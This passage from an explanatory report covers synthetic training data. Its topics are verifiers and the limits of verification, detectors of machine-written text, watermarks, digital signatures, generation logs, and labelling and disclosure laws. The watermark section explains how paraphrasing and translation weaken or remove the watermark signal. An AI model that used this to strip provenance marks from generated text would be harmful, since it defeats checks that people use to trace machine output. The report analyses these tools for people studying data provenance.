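*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

Without verification, the threshold *p*\* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, so the teacher can be wrong on most questions and still provide useful data. Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a simple linear classifier trained on the selected answers matches the best possible classifier when *p* is below the threshold. Above it, the classifier learns the opposite of the correct answers and gets every question wrong.

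The effect in the eigenvalue experiment was similar but less abrupt. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the teacher model that generated them, despite having 50 times the original amount of data. Keeping only accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the teacher once *p*\* reached about 0.65, so even a verifier that accepted roughly half of the wrong answers was good enough. The teacher was wrong about 80% of the time by the same standard, so the formula is only a rough guide outside the simple case.

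A news article has no single correct summary, which makes verification harder. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the best eighth of its summaries, measured by how many words each shared with the human summary. A model trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. But this verification relied on the human summaries, so the result does not show that developers can do without them.

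Two other verifiers needed no human summaries. Llama 2 selected the summaries it could predict best, and the model trained on these did better than the model that wrote them. Llama 3, which writes better summaries, selected no better than chance. A strong model is therefore not necessarily a good verifier of another model's text. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating *p*\* on a small sample before training.

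### Verifiers impose their own preferences

A verifier that improves a model at first may harm it later. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a training loop in which a verifier accepts only data close to its own estimate of the truth. Filtering removes random errors, so the model improves in the early rounds, but in the long run it converges on the verifier's estimate. If the true slope of a line is 5 and the verifier's estimate is 6, the model ends at 6. Making the verifier stricter changes only how fast this happens.

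The proof concerns linear regression, but the early benefit also appeared in a generator of handwritten digits trained on 500 images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining, its digits were clearer than at the start, whereas unfiltered retraining ruined them. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports the later reversal as well. A model trained on the same amount of reward-filtered synthetic data each round improved and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier progress.

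Selection can even undo the protection that comes from keeping old data, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026). They considered organisations such as hospitals, which can compare synthetic data only with their own records. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might reject a realistic note about a child because its files contain nothing similar.

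For a bell curve with 100 samples per round, accumulating data without selection keeps about 98% of the original variance on average, however long the loop continues. If each round adds only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero even though the original data stays in the collection, because that data becomes an ever smaller share and the added samples are all alike. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slow. Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of variety by having several organisations build a joint reference without exchanging their raw data.

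A model's own confidence is a particularly risky criterion for selecting training data. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues trained a model on the half of its answers it was most confident about, and it became more overconfident than when trained on a random half. Feng and colleagues' successful self-selection used almost the same criterion, but they tested one round and measured only word overlap with human summaries, which would not show whether unusual phrasing had disappeared.

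The choice of criterion therefore matters as much as the verifier's accuracy. In the iterated-learning study described earlier, selecting for usable content preserved irregular verbs, but in another experiment, a filter for acceptable grammar sped up the loss of variety.

Verification does not preserve a record of origins. A program that checks a mathematical solution accepts it regardless of which textbook or earlier model taught the teacher to write it. Verified text can therefore improve a student while leaving no trace of its sources. Filtering by content does not stop subliminal learning either. The verifier is also another possible origin of the student's habits, because it selects the text the student trains on. An auditor needs the rejected text to tell whether a habit came from the teacher or from the selection, so the developer has to keep that text on purpose.

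### Detecting machine-written text

Developers can use detectors of machine-generated text to favour human text in an unlabelled collection. Drayson and colleagues trained one on human text from ten fields and on the output of 27 language models. It correctly classified 94.8% of new texts from the same sources, but only 86.1% of texts from unfamiliar fields and a newer model, GPT-4.

Suppose the detector's 86.1% accuracy applies equally to human and synthetic text, and half of a collection is synthetic. Deleting everything the detector flags raises the human share from 50% to 86%, but it also deletes 14% of the human text. If the errors are concentrated in unusual writing, the filter removes the same material that is at risk of being lost through collapse.

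Drayson and colleagues reduced this risk by changing how often each text appeared in the training data. If *q* is the detector's estimate that a machine wrote a text, the text's chance of selection is proportional to

(1 − *q*)ᵇ,

where *b* is at least 1 and controls how strongly the sampling favours human-looking text. A doubtful text therefore appears less often but can still appear. No text could appear more than ten times.

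They tested the method in a loop with equal amounts of human and synthetic text. After nine generations, it lowered perplexity by 26% in GPT-2 with full sampling, compared with using all the text equally. In the other three tests with equal amounts, it lowered perplexity by 1.5% to 4.5%. The models also did better than models trained only on the human text, which suggests that some synthetic text was useful. But the method drew three times as many training examples as there were human texts, so part of this advantage may come from longer training.

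*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens whole batches of documents before training. It scores how far each batch lies from a sample of older human text by combining three measurements: how varied the vocabulary is, how fast word-sequence frequencies fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. In small tests with four generators, a synthetic document scored higher than a human one 81% to 97% of the time.

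False alarms depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human text flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents, which are naturally repetitive. Setting it separately for each field, with another 100 documents, lowered the rate to 4–7% in all six fields tested. Most of these documents came from templates, so the rates for real contracts or medical notes could differ.

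The score also ignores the direction of a deviation, so a batch with an unusually rich vocabulary can be as far from the reference sample as one with a poor vocabulary. Dialect text could therefore look suspicious if the reference sample contains only standard language.

Myakala and colleagues also showed that removing too much text can do harm, though their experiment found no benefit from filtering. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection of documents that was 70% synthetic and fine-tuned a model on it. Removing up to 60% of the collection made no difference, because the model learned nearly all the facts without filtering. Removing 75% deleted some of the documents that contained the facts, and the model then learned only five or six of the eight facts.

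A detector's verdict is useful for tracing only if the developer keeps the text and stores the verdict with it. Deleting the text removes evidence of where a model's habits came from. Even a correct verdict usually shows only that a text was machine-written, not which model wrote it.

### Watermarks and signatures

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds while it writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposed a widely studied version. A secret key and the previous token determine a random split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours green ones. Anyone with the key can later count the green tokens.

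If half of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens. A 200-token watermarked passage with 70% green tokens would have 140 of them instead of 100. The standard deviation of the count is about 7, so the passage would be 5.7 standard deviations above average. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages would have that many.

Paraphrasing weakens this signal because the division depends on neighbouring tokens. If a paraphrase keeps a quarter of the neighbouring pairs, the expected share of green tokens falls to

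0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50% = 55%.

A 200-token passage is then only 1.4 standard deviations above average, which also happens in roughly one of eleven unmarked passages. Regaining the original certainty would take 16 times as much text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) found that detecting a watermark after heavy human paraphrasing took about 800 tokens on average, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Translation replaces every token, so it should remove this kind of watermark completely. Rephrased and translated corpora are therefore likely to lose any watermark in their source pages, though the rephrasing model can add its own.

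A watermark can also leave a trace in a student model, which picks up a faint preference for the teacher's green tokens, as Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Under favourable conditions, they could detect this preference when only 5% of the student's training text carried the watermark. Unlike most remedies, watermarks can help with both tests. A developer can use them to filter or reweight synthetic text, and the owner of the key can use them to recognise a student. But they don't carry information about the human sources behind the teacher, and *ForTIFAI* notes that developers have not widely adopted them.

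To create a digital signature, the publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of a text and signs it with a private key. Readers can check the signature with a public key. Changing a single character breaks the match, so a paraphrase or translation loses the signature. However, a translator can sign the new version and include a reference to the old one, which creates a chain of records. The signature proves who vouched for a text and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a person wrote it. It is lost when someone copies the words without the record.

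### Archives and generation logs

Archives of text from before 2022 help with both tests, within the limits described earlier, since developers can train on them and researchers can use them as a baseline. But someone has to preserve the pages themselves, because a list of web addresses loses its value as sites change or disappear.

The log described earlier, of how a teacher generated each document, should also record how documents were selected. The SynthSentry software, for example, records the threshold for each screening decision, fingerprints of the reference sample and the scoring models, the reasons for flagging a batch, and the role of the person who approved the decision. A developer could use such records to test whether the teacher or the filter introduced a habit.

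The most reproducible corpus may also be the most harmful. A model that always writes the most likely token needs no random seed and writes the same text every time on the same software and hardware, so a log of prompts and model versions would be enough to regenerate every document. But this method raised SmolLM2's perplexity from 13 to 90 in nine generations. Conversely, a developer can verify synthetic answers and train a better model on them, but lose the record of their origins by throwing away the prompts, the rejected answers and the name of the teacher.

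### Legal duties to label text and describe training data

Several laws now require some record of synthetic text. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, as far as technically feasible. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty does not apply to systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. As a result, many pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished may carry no mark.

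China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on text from chatbots and similar services, and hidden labels in the file's metadata that include the provider's name or code. The hidden label could identify the company whose model wrote a text, but it is lost when someone copies the words into a new document. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text.

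Other rules require developers to disclose information about their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's template for this summary includes a section on synthetic data and the models that generated it. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their datasets and to say whether they used synthetic data generation.

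These summaries could show that a student learned from a particular teacher, which outsiders currently have to infer from the student's style. They do not require a record for each document. In the earlier example of the novelist's phrase, a summary might name the teacher model, but it would not show which answers contained the phrase or that the teacher had learned it from the novel.
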